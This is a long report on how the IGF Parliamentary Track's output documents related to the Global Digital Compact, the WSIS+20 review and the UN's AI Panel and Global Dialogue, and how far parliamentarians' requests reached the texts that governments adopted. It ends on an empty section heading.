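# The IGF Parliamentary Track, the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS+20 Review

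## What the track, the Compact and the review are, and how parliamentarians write their text

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts discuss public policy for the internet. It makes no binding decisions. Since 2019, members of parliament have had their own programme there, now called the IGF Parliamentary Track. They close it each year with a joint text called the output document.

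Over the same years, governments at the UN negotiated two larger texts on digital technology. One is the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 (the Compact), which called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The other came out of the WSIS+20 review, which took stock of the twenty years since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The review ended in December 2025 and made the IGF permanent. Parliamentarians made requests of both processes. The question is which of those requests appear in the texts that governments adopted, and whether the parliamentarians' documents helped to get them included. The answer depends largely on what kind of document parliamentarians write and whether anyone is required to read it.

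### The forum and the two UN processes

In the Tunis Agenda of 18 November 2005, adopted at the second half of WSIS, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the IGF as a forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". This meant it would be open to companies, civil society and technical and academic experts as well as governments. They gave the forum twelve tasks, mostly to discuss, facilitate, advise or publish. It may make recommendations "where appropriate", but under paragraph 77 it has no oversight function and is a non-binding process. It first met in Athens in the autumn of 2006.

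The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, a resolution of 16 December 2015, extended the forum's mandate for another ten years, so its future was open again in 2025. A Secretariat within the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) runs the forum from day to day, and a Multistakeholder Advisory Group appointed by the Secretary-General develops the annual programme. The IGF (2025) counted 262 sessions and more than 9,400 registrations for that year's meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway.

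The Compact is an agreement among UN member states. The General Assembly adopted it in New York in September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1). It is a political commitment, not a treaty. States promised, for example, to cooperate against the fragmentation of the internet. The Compact's AI provisions led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Others could submit views during the drafting, but states negotiated the wording.

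The WSIS+20 review also ended in a General Assembly resolution. The permanent representatives of Albania and Kenya to the UN led the process as co-facilitators, and they came to Lillestrøm in June 2025 to consult IGF participants. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describes several months of consultations and negotiations before the final meeting in New York. Member states adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote on 17 December 2025, according to the UN's record of the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Parliaments take no part in such decisions because governments represent their countries in the General Assembly, usually through their missions in New York.

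### How the track grew

The track began with Jimmy Schulz, a member of the German Bundestag, who had the idea of bringing legislators to the 2019 IGF in Berlin. The German parliament wrote directly to other parliaments, and there was money for members from the Global South. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *IGF 2019 Final Report* (2019), almost 150 members from 56 countries came. Schulz died on 25 November, four days before the members agreed their text, which they named the "Jimmy Schulz Call".

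That first text, the IGF's *Message from the Meeting of Parliamentarians* (2019), makes five recommendations, all to national parliaments. The parliamentarians urged one another to exchange good practice, protect human rights when legislating on cybersecurity, update old laws, consult companies, civil society and experts on new ones, and work towards an informal parliamentary group at the IGF. They promised to send the message to the Secretary-General, the Advisory Group and the national IGFs, but did not ask the UN for anything, and requests to international bodies came only later.

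In 2020, when the pandemic moved the IGF online, it held only a roundtable for parliamentarians. The IGF dates the extended track from 2021, when members of parliament attended online preparatory sessions before the annual meeting in Katowice, Poland. The first regional session took place at the African IGF in 2022, and by 2023 there were others in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. West African legislators also set up a standing network. The West Africa Internet Governance Forum's *West Africa Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance 2026* dates the network's launch to July 2024 in Dakar. Its members met again in Freetown in May 2026.

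The organizers want members of parliament to cooperate across regions, learn more about internet governance and be better equipped to legislate on it. The IGF's *Parliamentary Track Presentation* (2025) lists the track under "Capacity Development", next to travel support and the programme for newcomers. The stated aims do not include carrying parliaments' demands into UN negotiations, although by 2025 the members were plainly trying to do some of that.

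### Making the 2025 text, step by step

The closing session in Lillestrøm on 24 June 2025 illustrates the procedure well because the organizers explained it aloud and several participants objected to parts of the draft.

The IGF Secretariat for UN DESA, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) and Norway's parliament, the Storting, ran the 2025 track. The IPU is the global organization of national parliaments, founded in 1889 according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Kenyan Delegation* (2025). The Storting took part as the host country's parliament, a role that changes with the venue. Before the meeting, the organizers invited members to suggest themes in Arabic, English, French or Spanish.

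Members of parliament and parliamentary staff register through a separate link. The IGF aimed the programme at members of the relevant committees and others who work on digital policy. In 2025, close to 120 members and staff came from more than 30 countries, along with representatives of the European and Pan-African Parliaments. Fewer countries were represented than in Berlin six years earlier, though by 2025 legislators could also attend a regional session closer to home.

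The participants do not draft the text themselves. In the IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), Andy Richardson of the IPU explained that he, Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat and some others had tried to capture the points raised in discussion. They had a draft out on the morning of the second and last day, before at least two of the six working sessions had started. The programme of the West African track, held a month earlier, instead set aside an hour for members to work on their declaration in small groups.

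**Proposing changes.** Participants sent comments on the draft during the day, and Richardson went through them in a half-hour session that began late. He proposed accepting additions on the environmental impact of technology, on the inclusion of women, children and people with disabilities, and on the balance between security, free expression and action against hate speech. Some participants, whom he did not name, had also wanted to cut the references to the IGF, to taking part in international processes and to civil society. Richardson said these cuts were out of line with the majority of views and invited anyone to explain them, but nobody did.

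When the floor opened, a delegate from Algeria, speaking for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean, raised three reservations: each country should be able to regulate the digital space according to its own society and culture, the text should balance free expression against the fight against disinformation, and parliaments on the southern and eastern shores of the Mediterranean needed more support. Other speakers were impatient with the exercise. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Closing Closing Remarks and Key Messages From the Parliamentary Track* (2025) identifies one of them as Anne McCormick of the accountancy firm EY, who asked whether the group would come back in six months and review progress on each point. A participant from Egypt, attending a third IGF, wanted a table of what parliaments had actually done. A Kenyan speaker called for specific instruments, up to treaties or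 binding conventions.

Nobody voted on the text. Richardson said the organizers would clean up the document and circulate it, so they made the final decisions on wording after the session. The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025) shows what they decided.

| Proposal | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Add the environmental impact of technology | Added, with the energy use of AI systems and a clause on green digital policy |
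| Add people with disabilities to the groups at risk of exclusion | Added |
| Let each country regulate by its own legal and cultural standards | Added to the preamble |
| Support parliaments south and east of the Mediterranean | Added, but for the Global South as a whole |
| Delete references to the IGF and international processes | Refused |
| Delete references to civil society | Refused |
| Set a date to review progress on each point | Absent |
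| Work towards a treaty or convention | Absent |

A participant who proposed a modest addition had a good chance of getting it accepted, even late in the afternoon of the last day. Proposals to cut text failed, and so did any that would have committed the group to further work. The concession on sovereignty is smaller than it looks, because the members only note that each parliament regulates in its own way, and further down they still call for laws on online harms that comply with international human rights principles.

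The 2025 document exists in two versions. The one printed in the IGF's summary report on the Lillestrøm meeting lacks the environmental passages and the clause on each parliament's own legal framework, and is probably an earlier draft. The separate document dated 24 June is the one to quote.

The finished text becomes part of the formal record of that year's IGF, and the organizers send it to all national parliaments. In 2025 the members also asked for their conclusions to go to a world conference of parliamentary speakers in Geneva that July. The procedure does not oblige the General Assembly, or the diplomats who draft its resolutions, to consider the text.

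### Whose text it is

An output document is not binding, because the IGF has no power to bind anyone and the members who attend cannot commit their parliaments. Some travel in official delegations, but registration is enough to take part, and no parliament approves the text at any stage. "We, parliamentarians" at the head of the document therefore refers to the people who were in Lillestrøm that week. The Egyptian participant who asked for a table of results said, "we don't know what they're going to do with it in our Parliaments". Richardson replied that responsibility for acting was shared but lay first with the members, through the questions they raised at home.

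The document is still a fair guide to what legislators interested in digital policy could agree on in two days, as two officials heard it. It is weaker evidence of what parliaments want, especially where only one or two people had pressed a point.

The other limit predates the track. The Tunis Agenda defines internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes by "governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". Later paragraphs add intergovernmental and international organizations and acknowledge academic and technical experts. None of these passages mentions legislators. The UN General Assembly repeated the definition in 2015. In the preamble to its 2025 WSIS+20 resolution, it welcomed contributions from all these groups and from "other stakeholders", so legislators still have to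 fit into one of the listed categories.

Parliaments were arguably included all along, because the Tunis Agenda reserves authority over public policy to states and a parliament is part of the state. In practice, however, a ministry or a diplomat speaks for the state at the UN, and many members of parliament sit in opposition or on committees that oversee that ministry. Their views can reach New York through their own government, if it agrees with them, or through the general output of the IGF. The same preamble cites the outcomes of the 2025 IGF among the things the resolution builds on, but those outcomes cover a whole week of meetings, so the citation alone doesn't show that any negotiator read what the parliamentarians wrote.

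The next output document is due within days. The IGF has announced that the track will continue at its 2026 meeting in Nairobi. EDRi's *IGF 2026* notes that this meeting will be the first since the General Assembly made the forum permanent.

### Timeline

- **November 2019:** Parliamentarians from 56 countries agree the first joint message, in Berlin.
- **2020:** The IGF meets online and holds a parliamentary roundtable.
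- **2021:** The extended track begins, with preparatory sessions and a programme in Katowice.
- **2022:** The annual track meets in Addis Ababa, after a first regional session at the African IGF.
- **October 2023:** The track meets in Kyoto, while the Compact is still in preparation.
- **September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Compact.
- **December 2024:** The track meets in Riyadh.
- **23–24 June 2025:** The track meets in Lillestrøm, during the WSIS+20 review.
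- **17 December 2025:** The General Assembly adopts the WSIS+20 resolution.
- **July 2026:** The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **14–18 December 2026:** The IGF is due to meet in Nairobi.

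## What parliamentarians said about the Global Digital Compact

The last annual parliamentary track before governments adopted the Compact met in Kyoto in October 2023. Parliamentarians there mentioned the plan for a Compact but made no request about it. The next track met in Riyadh in December 2024, three months after the adoption, when parliamentarians could no longer change the wording. They welcomed the agreement and listed ways for parliaments to help carry it out.

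### Before the adoption

International IDEA's *A Global Digital Compact for Democracy* (2024) traces the Compact to September 2020, when the 193 UN member states adopted a declaration promising closer digital cooperation. A year later, the Secretary-General proposed a Global Digital Compact. The UN collected written views until April 2023. The Secretary-General's technology envoy led this consultation, with Sweden and Rwanda as co-facilitators, according to ECNL's *Global Digital Compact* (2023), which introduces a submission by two centres for non-profit law.

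The Secretary-General then set out his own proposals in a policy brief, the UN's *A Global Digital Compact*, before states negotiated the text. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* describes one of the states' informal meetings, where groups such as the G77 and China, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the European Union commented on a possible outline before the first draft was written.

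In November 2022, the IGF Secretariat published *Towards a Global Digital Compact*, a guide for legislators. After a chapter on the IGF and parliaments, it covers six subjects: access and inclusion, fragmentation of the internet, data governance, human rights online, safety and security, and AI governance. A table at the front matches these with the themes that the UN then expected the Compact to cover. For each subject, the guide explains the policy questions, reports what members of parliament said at earlier IGFs, and lists the relevant agreements and organizations.

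The guide is a briefing with two aims, which the Secretariat states in the introduction: to explain the IGF to members of parliament and to help them find their way through the issues. The Secretariat does not list gathering parliamentarians' views for the people drafting the Compact as an aim, and the only contributions it invites in the introduction are additions to the guide's lists of resources.

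The Kyoto meeting was a better opportunity, since it came eleven months before the adoption and the policy brief was already public. The parliamentarians took note of the brief in the preamble to the IGF's output document of 12 October 2023 and named three of its objectives, on trust and security online, people's control over their data, and flexible rules for AI and similar new technologies. In UN usage, "taking note" of a document means acknowledging it without approving or criticizing it. None of the nine numbered paragraphs that follow mentions the Compact, the summit due to adopt it or the governments negotiating it.

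Those paragraphs are mostly about good lawmaking. The members want digital legislation that protects human dignity, meets human rights obligations, focuses on outcomes rather than particular technologies, and is made through an open process that includes women, young people and marginalized groups. They want laws to work across borders, and they welcome the African Union's Data Policy Framework as one instrument that could help. They also call for users to have more control over their data, and for media literacy and fact-checking to counter disinformation. The only parties they address by name are their fellow parliamentarians, the IGF and the IPU.

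Some of this resembles the Compact, in which states later promised to let people give and withdraw consent to the use of their data, to make data rules interoperable and to roll out media literacy courses by 2030. The resemblance is poor evidence that the members influenced the Compact, because data protection was already a theme of the policy brief they were citing, and the Secretariat had listed it as an expected part of the Compact a year earlier.

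The published record of the consultation contains no written submissions from the IPU, the parliamentary track or any national parliament. The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 170 submissions from 2022 and early 2023, including some from governments, UN agencies, Google, the LEGO Group and several private individuals. Informal bodies linked to the IGF could also contribute, and the list includes its Leadership Panel, several of its issue groups, and regional and national forums such as those of Latin America and Italy.

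The list stops in April 2023, so there may have been a later approach to the negotiators. The IPU has been a permanent observer at the UN since 2002. According to the IPU's *Enhancing the role of parliaments*, this status does not allow it to take part in negotiations, but its representatives can try to influence a text by working with supportive member states. Such contacts may leave no public record.

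### What governments adopted

The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024. According to the Assembly's record of the debate, Russia objected that states had not agreed the text by consensus beforehand.

In the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, states set themselves five objectives:

1. Close all digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.
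2. Widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance.
5. Enhance international governance of AI, which is where the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue come from.

The Compact does not mention parliaments. Its lists of partners name the private sector, civil society, the technical community, academia, and international and regional organizations. States invite the same groups to endorse the Compact and take part in its implementation. The IPU could qualify as an international organization, but a national parliament fits none of these categories.

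The omission is odd, because several of the commitments need legislation. States promise that national laws on digital technology, surveillance and encryption will comply with international human rights law, and that people will have "legally mandated protections" for their data. In most countries a parliament has to pass such laws. The states wrote the Compact "as governments" and left each country to decide how to divide the work among its own institutions.

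The IGF fares better in the Compact, where states acknowledge it as the primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussing internet governance and commit to support it, with voluntary funding and efforts to bring in more participants from developing countries. They also intend to use the IGF and its national and regional offshoots to carry out the Compact, and they want the IGF's input when they review the Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in 2027. These passages give parliamentarians an indirect way to contribute, since the IGF can pass on what they say there. The Kyoto text can't be credited for these passages, because its only requests to the IGF concern the parliamentary track and contacts with other participants.

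In Action 55 of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which deals with partnerships, states recognize the importance of UN engagement with national parliaments (paragraph 83). Under point (d), they decide to deepen this engagement "in United Nations intergovernmental bodies and processes", in accordance with national legislation and while preserving the UN's intergovernmental character. They single out building on existing efforts to engage parliamentarians "to maintain support for the implementation" of UN agreements. This mainly gives legislators a role after states have reached an agreement. Action 55 has no specific provision on digital policy.

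The IPU took a more hopeful view. In *Statement by Dr. Tulia Ackson*, IPU President Ackson (2024) called Action 55 a "strong acknowledgement of the role of parliaments". In a statement by the IPU (2024), Secretary General Martin Chungong urged governments and the UN to give parliaments more space. The statement concerned the Pact as a whole and did not mention the Compact.

### The complaints in Riyadh

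Digital Watch's *IGF Parliamentary Track* (2024) has a transcript of the track's session on the Compact and WSIS, held on 16 December 2024. The moderator, Sorina Teleanu, who had edited the 2022 guide, began by asking who had known the acronym WSIS before coming. She counted four hands, which she said was slightly better than she had expected.

Isabel de Sola, from the office of the UN technology envoy, then suggested that parliaments hold hearings and briefings on the Compact's subjects. They could also go through its sixty or so paragraphs, pick out the three, five or twelve that mattered most in their countries, and press their governments on those. She asked them to tell the UN what was working and what was not. Teleanu encouraged members to contact their foreign ministries about the coming WSIS review.

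When the floor opened, the first speaker said that reviews of this kind involve executives but not parliamentarians. "We are not included in such things", the speaker said, adding that legislators knew of them only through contacts in civil society. Digital Watch's *Parliamentarians urged to bridge the global digital divide* attributes a version of this complaint to a South African delegate, but in the transcript the South African spoke next and made a different point. The first speaker had discussed the Compact with colleagues at home a few weeks earlier, and most of them had asked what it was. The speaker added that members of parliament approve budgets and won't approve money for commitments they do not understand. Another participant, who had followed the IGF since its beginning, complained that in some countries governments and parliamentarians do not work together at all.

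These remarks come from a few people who chose to attend, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But the officials on the panel did not dispute them. Muhammadou Kah, the Gambian ambassador who chaired the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, said the parliamentarians were right and that the UN needed to involve them more. De Sola answered that it was "okay, in a sense" not to know the names of the two processes, as long as countries worked out their priorities in their own terms. She admitted that the processes were hard to follow and said her office hoped to deliver a toolkit soon.

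Most of the proposals would help legislators understand the Compact, while fewer would give them a say in the next agreement. The output document included some of the proposals, usually in more general terms.

| Remedy proposed in the session | Result in the output document |
|---|---|
| Include parliamentarians in UN reviews | An invitation to UN organizations to engage systematically with parliaments |
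| Train members, as the International Telecommunication Union had just done in West Africa | An invitation to UN organizations to invest more in parliaments' digital skills |
| Extract the parts of the Compact that concern legislators | Absent, though UN organizations should raise awareness of the Compact |
| Write a toolkit that maps the Compact's priorities | Absent, though parliaments in each region could select priorities together |
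| Set up parliamentary organizations in every region | Absent, though the IGF should add parliamentary tracks to more regional and national meetings |

### The Riyadh output document

The members open the IGF's output document of 18 December 2024 by welcoming the Compact as "a landmark achievement in the area of digital policy". This is far warmer than their response in Kyoto, where they took note of the policy brief. They say that all stakeholders, "including parliaments", are now responsible for turning the Compact into practical action, in effect adding parliaments to a list from which governments had omitted them. They commit to doing their part through legislation, oversight and budgets.

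In paragraph 2(a), the members invite parliaments to agree on common priorities in their region, for example by selecting the Compact's most relevant recommendations. In paragraph 3(a), they call on parliaments to hold the executive to account on the Compact's five objectives through committee hearings, questions to ministers and plenary debates. Both paragraphs closely follow what de Sola, a UN official, had proposed two days earlier, although she spoke of national rather than regional priorities. Part of the legislators' programme therefore probably came from her.

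In paragraph 5, the members raise their complaint about exclusion and call on UN organizations to engage with parliaments, raise awareness of the Compact and report regularly on progress. They did not ask governments to consult parliaments before negotiating or to include legislators in their delegations, even though speakers in the session had blamed executives as well as the UN. The IPU's *Enhancing the role of parliaments* recommends both a parliamentary hearing before every major UN high-level meeting and regular meetings with the country's ambassador to the UN during negotiations. Such a hearing can still affect the government's position, unlike the hearings in paragraph 3(a), which can only check whether the government has kept its commitments.

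Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2024), a summary and transcript of the track's last session, says the document makes two bolder requests: that the General Assembly recognize the role of parliaments in internet governance, and that the IGF formalize their participation. Neither is in the final text. The organizers also did not announce any plan to deliver the document to diplomats in New York. In the IGF's transcript of the session, Andy Richardson of the IPU hoped the members' words would "echo" across the UN system, but the recipients he named were the IGF's closing plenary and the speakers of national parliaments.

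### What happened afterwards

The members tried to arrange a check on themselves. In paragraph 7 they invited national parliaments, UN organizations and other stakeholders to report progress and obstacles to the IGF and the IPU. In paragraph 8 they asked the two bodies to compile the replies and present a report at the next IGF, in Norway in June 2025. That left six months, and the members set no format or deadline for the replies.

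It is unclear whether the IGF and the IPU produced the report. Digital Watch records that participants at the closing session in Lillestrøm were asking for ways to track progress, so any report that existed by then had not satisfied them.

It is also unclear whether any national parliament has held a hearing or debate on the Compact. The closest example in the Riyadh transcript is the South African delegate's conversations with colleagues, which seem to have been informal.

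The recorded follow-up consists mainly of events to inform legislators. In October 2024, before the Riyadh meeting, the UN Development Programme and the IPU held an expert consultation on parliamentary engagement in digital policy, according to a report of the Secretary-General (UN, 2025). The organizers of the parliamentary track at the African IGF (2025) listed the Compact among the processes they wanted to introduce to parliamentarians. In February 2026, about 141 parliamentarians from 46 countries attended a hearing at the UN that included an update on the Pact for the Future and discussions of UN finances, public trust and democratic backsliding (IPU, 2026).

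## Parliaments and the UN's AI panel and AI governance dialogue

In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states promised to create two UN bodies on AI, the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue. They negotiated the details in New York between early 2025 and August 2025 and set them out in a separate resolution. The talks overlapped with the parliamentary track in Lillestrøm, so parliamentarians could have asked for a role in both bodies, but they did not do so in the track's own text. Their later contact with the AI Dialogue went through the IPU.

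### How states designed the two bodies

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) dates their first outline to 28 February 2025 and their first full draft to 19 March. They published four revisions before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), covers only non-military AI.

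| | AI Panel | AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years; at most two of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Selection | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names; the General Assembly appoints them | Open participation; the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session |
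| Task | Assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Discuss cooperation and share experience on seven topics, including safety, human rights and gaps in capacity |
| Output | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs if needed | A summary by the Co-Chairs |
| Timetable | A report to each Dialogue, and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |

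The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a risk but should not tell governments which law to pass. Candidates for the Panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The Dialogue is a place for discussion, much like the IGF, and has no power to make rules.

The planned outcome of the first two Dialogues changed from draft to draft. The UN General Assembly's second revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from early June, provided for a chapter on AI in the coming review of the Compact. The third revision, three weeks later, provided for a separate resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as contentious. In the fourth revision, of 17 July, this became a declaration that governments would negotiate and other stakeholders could endorse. Under the final version,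 which is weaker again, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, as one contribution to the review.

Parliaments do not appear in these three drafts or in the resolution. Legislators can join the Dialogue as part of their country's delegation or as "relevant stakeholders", a term that states left undefined. A legislator with the right expertise could apply to the Panel, but would serve as an individual. When states dropped the declaration, they also dropped the only provision that would have let an organization such as the IPU endorse the result.

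A request from parliamentarians in the spring of 2025 might still have come in time. Between the second and third revisions, negotiators made disclosure of interests compulsory and added open-source software to the Dialogue's topics. The drafts don't show who proposed these changes, or whether anyone proposed a role for parliaments.

### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The Panel took shape in the first half of 2026. On 1 July, the Secretary-General appeared at a press conference with its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Bengio is a computer scientist who founded the Canadian AI institute Mila. Ressa is a journalist, Nobel Peace Prize laureate and co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler.

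The Panel released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), the same day. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) highlighted a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly UN conference on uses of AI for development. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the meeting. The Panel presented its report on the first day.

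The next session is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its Co-Chairs. As Co-Chairs, they will lead the consultations on common understandings. The Assembly may then decide, during its review of the Compact, whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

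### What the track asked for on AI

In the IGF output document of December 2024, the parliamentarians in Riyadh observed that AI is "too important not to regulate" and too important to regulate badly. They called on parliaments to work with their governments towards agreement among UN member states on an international framework for governing AI. They also wanted parliaments to exchange information about their AI laws, work on a minimum code of ethics for new technologies and explore legislation that works across borders.

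Six months later, the output document of the June 2025 IGF in Lillestrøm no longer included the international framework, and its requests on AI were mostly about platforms and information. The members asked parliaments to set transparency and accountability standards for digital platforms' algorithms. They supported watermarks and similar marks that show where content came from. They also asked platforms to give researchers "preferential access to data and processes from generative AI systems". They called for parliaments to exercise "robust oversight" of digital policy as a whole.

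The Riyadh request for a framework came closest to what governments were discussing. A UN resolution on AI governance could have been a step towards such a framework, and it was in the draft for a few weeks in the summer of 2025. The revision that introduced it came out on 24 June, the same day the parliamentarians finished a text that no longer asked for a framework. They could hardly have reacted to the revision that day, but a parliament that had followed the Riyadh advice could have pressed its government during the months of negotiation before and after. It is unclear whether any did. States eventually settled for less than either a resolution or a declaration.

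Resolution 79/325 includes nothing like the request for researchers' access. The Panel works from existing research, and states gave it no right to demand data from companies. Transparency and accountability are among the Dialogue's topics, but they were already in the draft of early June, before the parliamentarians agreed on their 2025 text. The same item covers "human oversight", which means people supervising AI systems, not parliaments checking what governments do.

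Neither output document names the Panel or the Dialogue. No published account explains why, so the possible reasons are inferences.

In December 2024, states had agreed in the Compact to create the two bodies, but there was no draft to comment on. That may be enough to explain the omission in Riyadh. It doesn't explain the omission in Lillestrøm, because by then the second revision had set the place and year of the first Dialogue. The members even encouraged parliaments to engage with two other AI meetings, the AI for Good Global Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

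The subject of the 2025 track is a better explanation. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Roundtable Safeguarding Democracy in the Digital Age* (2025) describes a discussion in which AI came up as a technology that makes it harder to tell fact from fiction. The IPU organized a separate session on AI regulation at that year's IGF, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments*. Many members may also not have known about the negotiations in New York, since few in Riyadh had recognized the name of the WSIS process. Or the IPU, whose officials helped write the output documents, may have preferred to handle AI through its own programme. In both documents, members asked for reports on how parliaments were following up the IPU's AI resolution, which is consistent with such a preference but doesn't prove it.

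### The route through the IPU

The IPU's Assembly had adopted that resolution unanimously in Geneva in October 2024, two months before the Riyadh track. The IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025) summarizes it as a call for parliamentary oversight, international cooperation, and rules that balance innovation with safeguards. The resolution carries more formal weight than an output document because the IPU's members are parliaments.

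In November 2025, about 200 members of parliament, staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss how to act on the resolution. The IPU organized the conference with Malaysia's parliament, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, an organization of 180 legislatures. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, speakers described AI-generated material in election campaigns in Ireland, the Netherlands and the United States, and reported public concern about the power of a few countries and large companies. One session, outlined in *International cooperation*, presented the IGF as one of the forums where parliaments could take part.

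The participants agreed on the Kuala Lumpur Declaration, which has 13 recommendations. The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) reports that they called for international cooperation on global "redlines" for AI, meaning limits that nobody may cross. Most of the recommendations the IPU lists are for parliaments to act domestically, by assessing how ready they are for AI, reviewing their data protection and cybersecurity laws, supporting public education about AI, and investigating gender and other biases in its development.

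The IPU's committee on democracy and human rights followed this with a motion on 18 April 2026, at the IPU Assembly in Istanbul. In IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee makes four requests to member parliaments:

1. Carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations.
2. Choose members and staff to exchange experience on AI with other parliaments.
3. Take part in international processes on AI governance, including at the UN, so that parliamentary views are represented when international norms are drafted.
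4. Give members and staff access to independent expertise and continuing training.

The third request adds something the Lillestrøm text lacked on AI, although the committee doesn't name the Panel or the Dialogue either. The fourth responds to a problem that came up at nearly every later event. The committee counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken significant action on AI by early 2026, but added that many were struggling to keep up with the technology.

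The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a report on a May webinar, gives two examples that show how uneven parliaments' AI expertise is. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African committee on digital technologies, said that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand. South Africa was still building up AI training for its parliament. Its government had released a draft national AI policy for public comment in early 2026, then withdrew it after responses that included a complaint that AI had written parts of it. Ireland's parliament had created a committee solely for AI in November 2024. The committee could examine the use of AI in every government department and draw on an advisory council of academics.

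### The parliamentary events in Geneva

On 18 June 2026, less than three weeks before the first Dialogue, the IPU sent parliaments a briefing note, *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026). Because ministers and senior officials would speak in the governmental part of the meeting, the IPU advised members of parliament to ask their governments for a place in the national delegation and to try to get their views into the national position. This advice was more practical than anything in the Riyadh text, but it came three weeks after the UN's 28 May deadline for governments and stakeholders to apply to co-chair a thematic discussion. It is unclear whether the IPU applied, or how many legislators travelled with their delegations.

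The IPU, UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association organized an official side event at the Dialogue on how parliaments can make AI more transparent and accountable. It took place on 6 July, according to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) and the IPU's later account, although the IPU's event page for *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026) had listed 7 July as the proposed date.

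The IPU (2026) reports that the panellists did not want to leave AI governance to technical experts. They argued that parliaments routinely ask who decides, who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable. Jordan had built its rules from several legal instruments and was tracking progress against a national strategy. Romania had proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, while the United Kingdom was relying on its existing committees, all-party groups and expert advisers.

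This is a good argument for parliamentary scrutiny at home, but it doesn't by itself explain why legislators should take part in a UN meeting where governments already represent their countries. A stronger reason, from the IPU's briefing note, is that international frameworks and standards will set the terms for national AI laws. If so, governments may already have made some of the choices for legislators who wait for the outcome.

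The second event was a half-hour panel on the role of parliaments in national AI strategies, held at the AI for Good summit on 7 July. Speakers discussed how legislators can fund and oversee public uses of AI, with Jordan's work on water scarcity as one example. They also said many parliaments, especially in the Global South, needed better technical advice and research support, and asked the international system to help. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association made the same complaint about the week as a whole, saying that international programmes had focused heavily on governments' readiness for AI and that legislatures needed support as well.

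These two positions are in some tension, since the organizers wanted elected politicians to decide on AI but admitted that many of them lacked the knowledge to do it well. The usual answer is that experts can estimate a risk and politicians can decide whether to accept it. This requires a parliament to have advisers who do not depend on the government or the companies it is supposed to scrutinize, which is presumably why the Istanbul motion calls for independent expertise.

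Little of this is visible in the Dialogue's official results. The abstract of the Co-Chairs' summary, the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
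- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions parliaments. The reference to institutional capacity is closest to what the parliamentarians wanted, but resolution 79/325 had put capacity on the Dialogue's agenda from the start. The full summary may still record the side event, but its main conclusions do not include parliaments.

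### Extreme risks and the webinar with the IGF

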